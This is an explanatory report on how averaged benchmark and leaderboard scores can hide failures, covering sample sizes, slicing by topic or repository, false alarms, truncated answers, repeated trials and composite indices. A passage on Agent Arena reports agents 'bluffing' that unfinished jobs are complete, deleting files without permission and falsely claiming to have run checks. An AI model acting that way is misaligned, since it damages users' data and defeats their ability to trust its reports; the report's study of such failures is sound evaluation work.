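| 27 | 90% | 79% to 101% | 74% to 97% |
| 24 | 80% | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% |
| 9 | 30% | 14% to 46% | 17% to 48% |

The drop from 27 to 9 is clearly not chance, because even the top of the new interval is far below the bottom of the old one. A drop from 27 to 24 could easily be chance, so thirty items are enough to reveal a collapse but not a moderate decline. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within three points takes nearly 400 items per slice.

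Related items make an average less precise. Ten questions about one passage, or ten bugs in one part of a program, give an evaluator less information than ten unrelated items would, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

Splitting Arena's votes by topic leaves even smaller samples, because the votes are spread across many models. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models into topics, trying between 100 and 600 topics. Using more topics made each one more specific, but the models' intervals overlapped more often. They settled on 400, which leaves an average of about 340 votes per topic, or 13 per model.

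Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for SQL, a language for querying databases, takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts were about SQL, so the site would need between 500,000 and 830,000 votes in total, which they round up to a million. They instead trained a language model on 1.5 million votes to predict a separate leaderboard for any prompt. Votes on similar prompts can then inform the ranking for a rare topic, but that ranking is a prediction and could miss a failure unlike anything in the earlier votes.

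### False alarms

Looking at many slices also means that some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on everything, and an evaluator splits 990 items into 33 slices of 30. The chance that a particular slice scores 23 out of 30 or lower is only 2.6%. The chance that at least one of the 33 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.026)^{33} \approx 58\%$$

So the evaluator will probably find a slice with an accuracy of 77% or less, even though the model has no weakness. A score of 9 out of 30 would almost never occur by chance.

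Comparing many models causes the same problem. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. If the six tests had been independent, the rate would have been 26%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six small models that had answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Of the 15 pairs, five seemed to differ significantly before the correction and three after it. One of those three was so close to the threshold that it was not significant under another reasonable method.

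In the hospital's test, the new version got 18 dose questions wrong that the old one had got right, and it corrected none of the old version's errors on dose questions. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 18 would go the same way about once in 131,000 tests. That is well below the corrected significance threshold for 33 slices, which is about 1 in 660. If only six answers had changed, all from right to wrong, accuracy on dose questions would have dropped from 90% to 70%, and the chance would be 1 in 32. That would be significant if the hospital had tested only one slice, but not if it had tested 33.

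The correction therefore prevents false alarms but makes the test miss some real failures, and a fall to 70% on drug doses would be a serious one. The hospital can avoid much of this trade-off by deciding before the test to compare only the dose questions, which means one comparison instead of 33. If a slice looks bad only after the test, the hospital can write new questions of that kind and retest both versions on them.

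## What has been found beneath the published averages?

A hospital worried about drug doses can label the dose questions before it runs a test. Most benchmarks have no such labels, or only broad ones like MMLU's 57 subjects, so anyone looking for a hidden failure first has to decide how to group the items. Researchers have done this in quite different ways.

### Slices drawn from a model's own predictions

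Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the model being tested to divide the benchmark into parts. Their measure, HARMONY, gives a single number for how evenly the model performs across those parts.

They show the model each question with its correct answer and record the probability it gives to every possible next token at each position. They then average these into one probability distribution per question. Two questions count as similar if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions is small. A clustering program sorts similar questions into groups, trying every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keeping the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups.

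These groups are the slices. Suppose there are *m* of them, and slice *k* has a share *w*ₖ of the items and an accuracy of *a*ₖ, while the mean over all items is *ā*. HARMONY gives each slice a mass *p*ₖ, which is large if the slice is large and its accuracy is close to the mean:

$$p_k = \frac{w_k\, e^{-((a_k-\bar a)/b)^2}}{\sum_{j} w_j\, e^{-((a_j-\bar a)/b)^2}}$$

The number *b* sets how fast the mass shrinks as a slice's accuracy moves away from the mean. It depends on how widely the slices' accuracies typically spread, with a minimum of two percentage points. HARMONY is the entropy of these masses, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its largest possible value:

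$$H = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k \log p_k$$

*H* is 1 when all slices have the same mass and close to 0 when one slice has nearly all of it. If a model scores 80% on each of four equal slices, *H* is 1. If it scores 90% on three of them and 50% on the fourth, the mean is still 80%, but the fourth slice's mass is almost zero and *H* falls to log 3/log 4, or about 0.79.

HARMONY also falls when a test is unbalanced, even if the model does equally well on every slice. Suppose one slice has 90% of the items, another has 10%, and the model scores 80% on both. The mean is accurate for both slices, yet *H* is only 0.47, well below its value for the test with the 40-point gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues meant the measure to respond to both unbalanced tests and uneven models, but a reader can't tell from a low value which caused it and still has to look at the slices.

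The program's groups were checked on a test written for the purpose, with four known subjects. Each question had two rewordings and two lookalikes with different answers. HARMONY values calculated from the program's groups agreed closely with those calculated from the real subjects.

HARMONY was measured on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, using 36 open models. It tended to vary more from model to model on benchmarks where its average was low (correlation −0.79). On such a benchmark, the overall score may summarise one model's performance well and another's badly.

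Removing items that were too similar to one another left accuracy fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of biomedical papers, accuracy shifted substantially, often by more than chance would explain. The procedure exaggerates this contrast somewhat. It removed as little as 5% of the items from the benchmarks whose items were most evenly spread and up to half from the least even, and removing half of a test usually changes its score more. Still, a PubMedQA score seems to depend a good deal on how many near-duplicate questions the test contains, which matters to anyone using it to choose a medical model.

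Evenness can also change while the average barely changes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tracked two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, through training. HARMONY dipped early and then rose steadily, while accuracy changed only slightly. Larger models were more even in the Gemma and OLMo families but less even in the Qwen and Llama families.

The slices come from each model's own predictions, so they differ between models. One model's weak slice may have no counterpart in another's, so the slices can't show that one model is worse than another at, say, microbiology. Uzunoğlu and colleagues reply that a fixed list of subjects may miss the divisions that matter for a particular model. That is a reasonable argument for a developer studying one model, but buyers are usually choosing between several. For that purpose, the fixed slices that the team made by grouping questions with a separate small language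 model look more useful. They gave a similar overall picture of the benchmarks, and they also work for commercial models whose developers don't release the full probabilities.

### Equal totals, different subjects

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* uses fixed labels throughout. Its collection, BenchHub, has 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks. A small language model labels each item by subject, the skill it requires, and whether it depends on a particular culture. On a validation set, the model got 87% of subjects and 97% of skills right.

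The study tested 15 open models on 32,954 of the English items and compared pairs whose overall accuracies were within five points of each other. For each pair it calculated a "profile gap", the average absolute difference between the two models' category accuracies. If one model is six points better at science and the other six points better at art, the overall gap can be zero while the profile gap is six.

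| Comparison of near-equal models | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.24 points |
| By subject | 4.70 points |
| By skill | 5.02 points |
| By cultural dependence | 4.49 points |

Absolute differences never cancel out, so chance alone would produce some profile gap even between identical models. But if the items were spread evenly over BenchHub's six broad subjects, chance would add less than a point. Wrong subject labels would mostly make the differences look smaller, so the real gaps may be a little larger.

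The order of models also changed between subjects. Of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 models, 31 (29.5%) had a different leader in Science than in Art & Sports. Someone who picked the model with the higher total would quite often have picked the worse one for their subject.

BenchHub also shows that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the mix of subjects in it. About 65% of the English items fell outside their benchmarks' stated subjects. More than half of MMLU is about the humanities and social science, compared with about a quarter of Chatbot Arena's prompts. KMMLU, a Korean counterpart of MMLU, is 76% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model may therefore score lower on KMMLU than on MMLU because it is weaker in those subjects rather than in Korean.

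Models scored poorly on MMLU's Virology questions mostly because the questions were faulty, so a low score on one part of a benchmark doesn't always mean the model is weak.

### Django and the rest of SWE-bench

SWE-bench's tasks already have a natural label, the project they come from. The public dataset for SWE-bench Verified lists the repository of every task:

| Repository | Tasks | Share of the score |
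|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 6.4% |
| Astropy | 22 | 4.4% |
| xarray | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest | 19 | 3.8% |
| Pylint | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests | 8 | 1.6% |
| Seaborn | 2 | 0.4% |
| Flask | 1 | 0.2% |

Django supplies almost half of the tasks, and the top five projects supply 83%. A model that improved by ten points on Django alone would gain 4.6 points overall. Its average would still rise if it also lost the ability to fix anything in Pylint, Requests, Seaborn and Flask, because that would lower its score by at most 4.2 points. Brand and Denain, in an analysis for Epoch AI, similarly conclude that the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can fix small bugs in a few well-known Python projects.

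A macro-average would not fix this, because Flask's single task would count for a twelfth of the score. A full table of results by repository would not help much with the smaller projects either. If a model resolves six of the eight Requests tasks, the Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 41% to 93%. Only Django and perhaps SymPy have enough tasks for a useful score of their own.

Some projects also need abilities that barely affect the overall score. In the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues found images in 32% of the issues from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, but in only 2% of issues overall. A model that can't read images is at a disadvantage on Matplotlib issues, but this lowers its average very little.

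Similar totals can also hide the fact that two models solve rather different tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave models the files that needed changing, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and the larger SWE-Llama model resolved 91. Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did, or about 38, so SWE-Llama resolved more than 50 tasks that Claude 2 did not.

Dividing the tasks by difficulty is also useful. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 45 of Verified's 500 tasks, or 9%, would take an experienced developer more than an hour. A model could fail all of them and still score 91%, above the top score of 80.9% in early 2026. A high score on Verified is therefore weak evidence that a model can do long tasks.

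Every task in SWE-bench Verified is in Python. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 63% of those tasks but 43% of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine other programming languages. The two sets contain different tasks, so language may not explain the whole gap. Deng and colleagues found that results on SWE-bench Pro also varied widely by language and repository. At launch, some models resolved over 30% of the Go and Python tasks, while results in JavaScript and TypeScript ranged from almost 0% to over 30%, depending on the model. In some repositories no model resolved more than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models resolved more than 50%.

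Pro's public part has only 11 projects across four languages, or two or three per language, so a difference in scores between Go and TypeScript could easily come from a few codebases. The effect of the size of the change is even harder to isolate. Pro's fixes are much longer than Verified's, but its tasks also come from other projects and give the model extra requirements.

### Experts, occupations and languages on Arena

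In November 2025, LMArena added an Expert category to its leaderboard, containing the 5.5% of prompts that require the deepest and most specific reasoning. Its older Hard category includes about a third of all prompts. LMArena also began publishing separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including software, medicine and healthcare, and law and government.

A weakness on Expert prompts barely affects the overall ranking. Suppose two models are level on everything else, but one is 100 points behind on Expert prompts and so wins only 36% of those votes. Its overall win rate is

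$$0.945 \times 0.50 + 0.055 \times 0.36 = 0.492$$

which puts it about five points behind. That is roughly the margin of error for a leading model with 20,000 votes.

The Expert ranking is much less precise. If 5.5% of those 20,000 votes are on Expert prompts, the model has about 1,100 Expert votes and a margin of error of over 20 points either way. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which compared general and expert prompts in December 2025, argues that the Expert ranking is good at telling the best models apart. The ranking may well produce larger gaps between models, but the margins of error are worth checking before making much of a move of three or four places.

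Some models' ranks change considerably with the language or difficulty of the prompts. In spring 2024, Llama 3 70B reached the top of the English ranking but stood lower in the overall one, which includes other languages. The smaller Llama 3 8B was about level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts, but LMSYS reported that it ranked much lower on hard prompts. A Polish company that needed help with difficult code therefore had good reason to disregard both models' English results.

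Chiang and colleagues measured differences between topics more directly. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on recommending films. These win rates correspond to gaps of about 585 and 23 points on Arena's scale. With only 30 prompts per topic, the confidence intervals are wide, but not wide enough to explain the difference.

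The judge was closely related to GPT-4, one of the models it compared, which weakens the experiment. Arena (2026) reported that AI judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick them. But a general bias towards GPT-4 would have helped it with both films and games, so such a bias doesn't explain why the lead almost disappeared.

Arena now accepts that one ranking is not enough. When it split its web-development leaderboard into categories in May 2026, it wrote that aggregated leaderboards "obscure key performance differences". In August it added categories to its agent ranking because people were giving agents such varied work.

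### Failures that voters miss

Splitting votes by topic doesn't reveal a kind of mistake that voters overlook in every topic. In its check of factual claims, Arena found that models were least accurate on legal and government questions and largely accurate in mathematics, though it describes the variation between fields as slight. Voters have preferred the newer models from nearly every company, but the factual accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same over the past year. As of July 2026, the old Gemini 2.5 models were still the most accurate in Google's series.

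Agents make the voter's job harder still. An agent may run dozens of commands before it reports back, and few users will read them all. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which doesn't rely on votes between two answers. It gives each user's job to a randomly chosen model and collects five signals from what follows:

| Signal, as defined in June 2026 | What counted in the model's favour |
|---|---|
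| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task was "approve" |
| Praise versus complaint | The user's messages contained more praise than complaint |
| Steerability | When the user corrected the model, the user accepted the fix |
| Bash recovery | After a failed command, the model needed few further commands to get one to work |
| Tool hallucination | The model never tried to use a tool that doesn't exist |

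Bash is a program for running typed commands on a computer. The last two signals don't require the user's opinion, since the evidence comes from the computer's responses.

For each signal, Arena calculates what it calls net improvement. If *Y* is the outcome of a session and there are *M* models, model *i*'s net improvement is roughly

$$E[Y \mid i] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} E[Y \mid j]$$

This is the model's average outcome minus the average outcome for a model picked at random. Arena assigns models at random, so a model can't score well merely because users choose it for easier jobs. Recent sessions count more than old ones.

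Arena then averages the results for the five signals, so its headline figure can hide failures as any other mean can. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with a net improvement of 12.19%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 10.86%. If Claude's rate of confirmed success had been seven points lower and the other four signals unchanged, it would have lost that lead. A model could also invent tools more often and still keep its average by pleasing users more.

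Failures that an agent conceals are more serious. Arena noticed that agents sometimes present a job as complete when they have left part of it undone, which it calls "bluffing". Users who are fooled will click "approve" and may even praise the agent, so bluffing can raise a score that depends on their reactions.

In October 2026 Arena therefore introduced the Alignment Index, which measures misbehaviour in records of agent sessions. According to LMArena's changelog, its signals include unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The first index covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and Arena found that newer generations generally did better. But even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks.

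The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model, enough to detect a failure that happens in one session out of twenty. But if an agent deletes a user's files once in 5,000 sessions, there is about an even chance that Arena would see no case. Even with no cases in 3,300 sessions, the true rate could be nearly one in a thousand, and a company running thousands of sessions a day would soon notice failures that frequent.

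### Scores that ignored the absence of errors

Arena redefined two of Agent Arena's signals within five months of launching it because they didn't credit models for avoiding mistakes. One of them, steerability, measured how often a model fixed an error after a user corrected it, so getting things right the first time didn't count.

Two invented models show how badly this could go wrong:

| In 100 turns | Model A | Model B |
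|---|---|---|
| Turns the user had to correct | 20 | 4 |
| Corrections the model carried out successfully | 18 | 3 |
| Old kind of score: share of corrections carried out | 90% | 75% |
| Turns that needed no correction | 80% | 96% |

The old method favours Model A, although its user had to intervene five times as often. Since 30 September 2026, Arena has scored every turn it can judge, and it penalises a model more when the user has to repeat a correction than when the first correction works. LMArena said that the newest leading models need fewer corrections than others and that the old score had not reflected this advantage.

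The bash signal had the same flaw. It counted how many turns a model took to recover after a failed command, and included only sessions with a failure. Suppose Models A and B each run 100 commands. Ten of Model A's commands fail, but the next command works each time. Model B has only four failures, but they come in a row. Model A scores better on the old signal because it recovers faster. On 12 October Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability and began to measure failures per command, which gives Model A a failure rate of 10% and Model B a rate of 4%.

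Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its simple rules had counted a search that found nothing as an error, and had missed real errors in chains of commands, where a later command can hide an earlier one's failure. Arena now uses a language model to identify what each command was for and whether it worked, though the model can also make mistakes.

Both old scores were averages over only the occasions when something had already gone wrong, and the models determined how many such occasions there were. The new bash score has a milder version of this problem, because a model can dilute its failures by running many trivial commands. A count of failures per finished job would be harder to dilute. Arena said many models' bash scores shifted with the change and promised to recalculate past scores under both new definitions. It updated the signals again on 18 November, when it introduced an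 Agent Arena Index, so scores from different months of 2026 may not measure the same thing.

### Answers that ran out of room

A score of zero on an item can mean that the model gave a wrong answer or that it never got to give one. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, separated the two. They gave 150 problems from the MATH benchmark to three of Alibaba's Qwen models and two models from DeepSeek, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. The models had to write out their reasoning first and put the answer on the last line, so a long solution could hit the limit before the answer appeared. A program marked the results:

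| Outcome on MATH | Qwen (450 responses) | DeepSeek (300 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 373 (82.9%) | 225 (75.0%) |
| Finished with an answer marked wrong | 24 (5.3%) | 68 (22.7%) |
| Cut off before the final answer | 49 (10.9%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| Other | 4 (0.9%) | 2 (0.7%) |

Of the 77 responses for which Qwen got no credit, 49 had been cut off before they were finished. Its accuracy of 82.9% counts these as wrong answers, which makes it look as if Qwen got about one problem in six wrong. The same limit cut off no responses on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A limit that has no effect on one benchmark can therefore lower accuracy on another by 11 points.

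Some unfinished answers would have been wrong even if the model had finished them. When Yang and Hou reran the DeepSeek models with a limit of 8,192 tokens, all five cut-off attempts reached a final answer, and three were right. They didn't run Qwen on MATH with the higher limit, so nobody knows how many of its 49 unfinished answers would have been right. Whether a cut-off should count as a failure also depends on how the model will be used. If a company's product limits responses to 2,048 tokens, its customers won't see the final answer either.

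In the table, Qwen also appears better than DeepSeek at mathematics, by 7.9 points. Yang and Hou had three AI judges recheck answers that the program had marked wrong, and when they accepted only those that all three judges called correct, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points. Many of DeepSeek's "wrong" answers were apparently right but in a form that the program didn't recognise.

This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's models are better. The judges looked only at rejected answers, so rechecking could raise a score but never lower it, and they checked 70 of DeepSeek's responses but only 24 of Qwen's. Yang and Hou warn that the reversal reflects both the judges and the choice of answers to check. Even so, a lead of almost eight points depended on how a program compares two mathematical expressions and on the length limit for the models' responses.

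### Right once and right every time

Most published scores come from asking each question once. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they required a model to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of each question, those five averaged 86%.

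A single score of 97% fits two very different models. One always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the rest right. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question, whichever it is. Asking everything five times and averaging the results would still give both about 97%. But if a question counts only when all five answers are right, the first model keeps its 97%, while the second falls to

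$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

The first model is easier to work with, because its users can learn which questions not to give it. The real models' results look more like the second model's, though some of their failures may come from the changed wording rather than from chance. If both percentages are shares of all 544 questions, a typical leading model gets about 16 questions wrong on one try but is unreliable on about 76.

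The same thing happens with harder tasks, such as the 138 in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently. Many of those tasks were faulty, but when a model passes a task on only some runs, whether it gets credit in any single run depends on luck.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. Their own total score also hides a weakness in visual perception. Perception mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with those than with questions about text. A company that only needs a model to read text can probably expect fewer errors than the total score implies, and one that needs it to read photographs or diagrams should expect more.

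## Can scores from different benchmarks be combined, and when is one number enough?

Averaging within one benchmark can hide a failure, but the items share a unit. An exam score, a resolved rate and an Arena score have different units and no common zero. Any rule for averaging the three therefore sets how many points on one are worth a point on another, though the people using the rule may not know that ratio.

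### Five ways to combine scores

Three invented models show how much the rule matters:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 91% | 90% | 80% |
| Repair tasks | 62% | 80% | 58% |
| Arena score | 1,470 | 1,465 | 1,500 |
| Mean of raw scores | 541 | 545 | **546** |
| Mean after rescaling | 0.44 | **0.64** | 0.33 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | **1.67** | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Mean win rate | **67%** | 50% | 33% |

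The mean of raw scores treats one Arena point as equal to one percentage point. C has the highest mean although it is last on both the exam and the repair tasks, because its 35-point Arena lead over B is larger than B's leads of 10 and 22 points on the other two benchmarks combined. A 35-point lead means winning only 55% of votes under Arena's formula.

Rescaling sets the lowest score on each test to 0 and the highest to 1, which puts B first. A gap of 35 Arena points now counts as much as 22 points on repair tasks or 11 on the exam. These ratios depend on which models are in the table, so adding a very weak one would change them.

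Mean rank ignores the size of the gaps. A's one-point lead over B on the exam counts as much as B's 18-point lead on repair tasks, and A comes first. Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. It produces the same order as mean rank if every model took every test and there are no ties.

The remaining method assumes that each model has one hidden ability and estimates the value that best explains all its scores. It needs results from many models, so a table of three models can't illustrate it.

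An easy precaution is to combine the scores in more than one way. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) compared an Italian company's model with 15 others by both score and rank. By either measure, the model did better than the four other Italian models and worse than GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B, so those conclusions don't depend on whether score or rank is used.

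### Varied tasks, unstable rankings

With mean win rate, a model that nobody would choose can decide which of two others comes first. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example in which nine tasks rank three models, here called X, Y and Z, before a newcomer, N, joins them:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
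|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, N, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, N |

Before N joins, X and Y have 10 wins each, counting one win for every rival beaten on every task. N doesn't change the order of the other three on any task, but Y beats N on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six. Y now leads X by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print the equivalent of 17 for X, apparently a slip.)

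The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some flaw of this kind is unavoidable in elections with three or more candidates. Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a rule uses only the tasks' rankings and must produce a consistent overall order whatever those rankings are. It can't then meet all three of these conditions:

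- If every task puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Mean win rate violates the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores because they use the size of the gaps between scores, but the result then depends on the units each benchmark uses.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily real rankings change. For seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, they calculated how much the order of the models varies between tasks within each benchmark. They then searched for the irrelevant change that would disturb the overall ranking most. For win rates, they added weaker models. For averages, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task but should leave their order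 the same.

The more the tasks disagreed, the more the ranking could move, with a correlation of 0.96 for the averaged benchmarks. The worst change reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six quite different tests, and 11% on GLUE, whose nine language tasks are more alike.

These are worst cases, and ordinary changes would do less damage. Adding random answers to a task has the same effect on an average as giving the task less weight, so the finding for averages means only that the ranking depends on the weights when tasks disagree. A benchmark can avoid this by using tasks that all measure much the same thing, but then there is little reason to have several.

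Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, are more optimistic. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, but real measurements rarely disagree in every possible way. The researchers studied 22 models' accuracy, speed and response length on MMLU's 57 subjects, and ranked one model above another if it ranked higher on most of the measures. Under this rule, adding a model can't change the order of two others.

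However, majority preferences can form a cycle. In Formal Logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. Across all the combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tried, the rule still gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so 100% of the time for sets of three slightly different accuracy measures, where consistency was least needed, and 81% of the time for sets with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. When there is no consistent order, they recommend a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group.

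### Item response theory

Item response theory is one way to fit a hidden ability. In the version that Hofmann and colleagues use, the probability that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, its chance is 88% on an item with a discrimination of 2, but only 62% on one with a discrimination of 0.5.

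An item gives *a*ⱼ²*p*ᵢⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ) units of information about a model's ability. For a model with a 50% chance of answering either item correctly, the sharper item gives as much information as 16 of the less sharp items. It gives about a hundredth as much information about a model whose ability is three units above the item's difficulty, because that model will almost certainly answer correctly.

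Fluid Benchmarking works like an adaptive school test. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative remaining item, so stronger models get harder questions. Hofmann and colleagues, who developed the method, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. They then tested six other models at many stages of their training.

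One of their measures was how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another test of the same ability. Another was how much scores jumped around between one stage of training and the next:

| Method | Error in predicted rank, 10 items | Error in predicted rank, 500 items | Jumpiness of scores, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, fitted ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
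| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Estimating a model's ability improved the predictions, and choosing questions adaptively made the scores steadier. The adaptive method also mostly avoided questions with wrong answer keys. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 such questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive sample of the same size. Strong models do little better than weak ones on these questions, so their discrimination is low and the method rarely selects them.

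That efficiency can hide failures, because a strong model gets few easy questions and the test would probably miss a basic skill the model had lost. The difficulty estimates also need regular updating, because a fixed set of models can't show which questions are harder among those that none of them could answer. Fitting a single ability across all six benchmarks also worked worse than fitting one for each, which is a reason for caution about reducing everything to one scale.

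### Two indices in use

A composite index combines the scores from several benchmarks into one number. Two of the best known in 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, work quite differently.

The Intelligence Index is a weighted mean. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the November 2026 version gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

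| Category | Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across office software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific jobs in a terminal | 15% |
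| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: accuracy (10%) and not inventing answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions without options | 10% |

AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating, which Artificial Analysis must convert before averaging it with percentages. It subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. A lead of 100 rating points becomes five percentage points on that benchmark and 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of the same lead. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so that later rating changes don't shift old scores.

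Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not suit every use and mainly covers English text. The company also changes the benchmarks quickly. It dropped MMLU-Pro in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September, and it added five of the nine current benchmarks in September and October, not counting new versions of older ones. Scores from spring and November therefore aren't comparable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. If *C*ₘ is the capability of model *m*, and *D*_b and *α*_b are the difficulty and slope of benchmark *b*, then

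$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model took tests 1 and 2 and a new model took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 link tests 1 and 3. The index can therefore compare models released years apart, even when the old tests are too easy for the new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper and supplied some of its authors, though Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

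The weights in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) come from a statistical fit and aren't set by hand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty level. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A benchmark whose results don't follow the common pattern will look noisy and have less influence on the index, even if it measures the skill a particular buyer needs.

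Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses a model's best score across different settings for each benchmark, so it describes what the model can do at its best. Epoch AI also warns that a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks.

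Neither index includes votes from people. The comparisons behind AA-Briefcase come from AI judges, and Epoch AI leaves out Arena-style ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. A high rank on either index therefore doesn't show that people will like a model's answers.

### How far benchmarks agree

ECI works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

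If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 will disagree about which of two randomly chosen models is better about 23% of the time. Epoch AI points out that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover many years of models, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Buyers mostly choose among recent models, for which the agreement is probably weaker.

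Nobody is sure why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that models may have a general ability, like IQ in people, or that companies may be working on many fields at once. The difference matters for rare tasks, because a general ability should carry over to fields that no benchmark covers, while separate work on each field would leave neglected ones behind.

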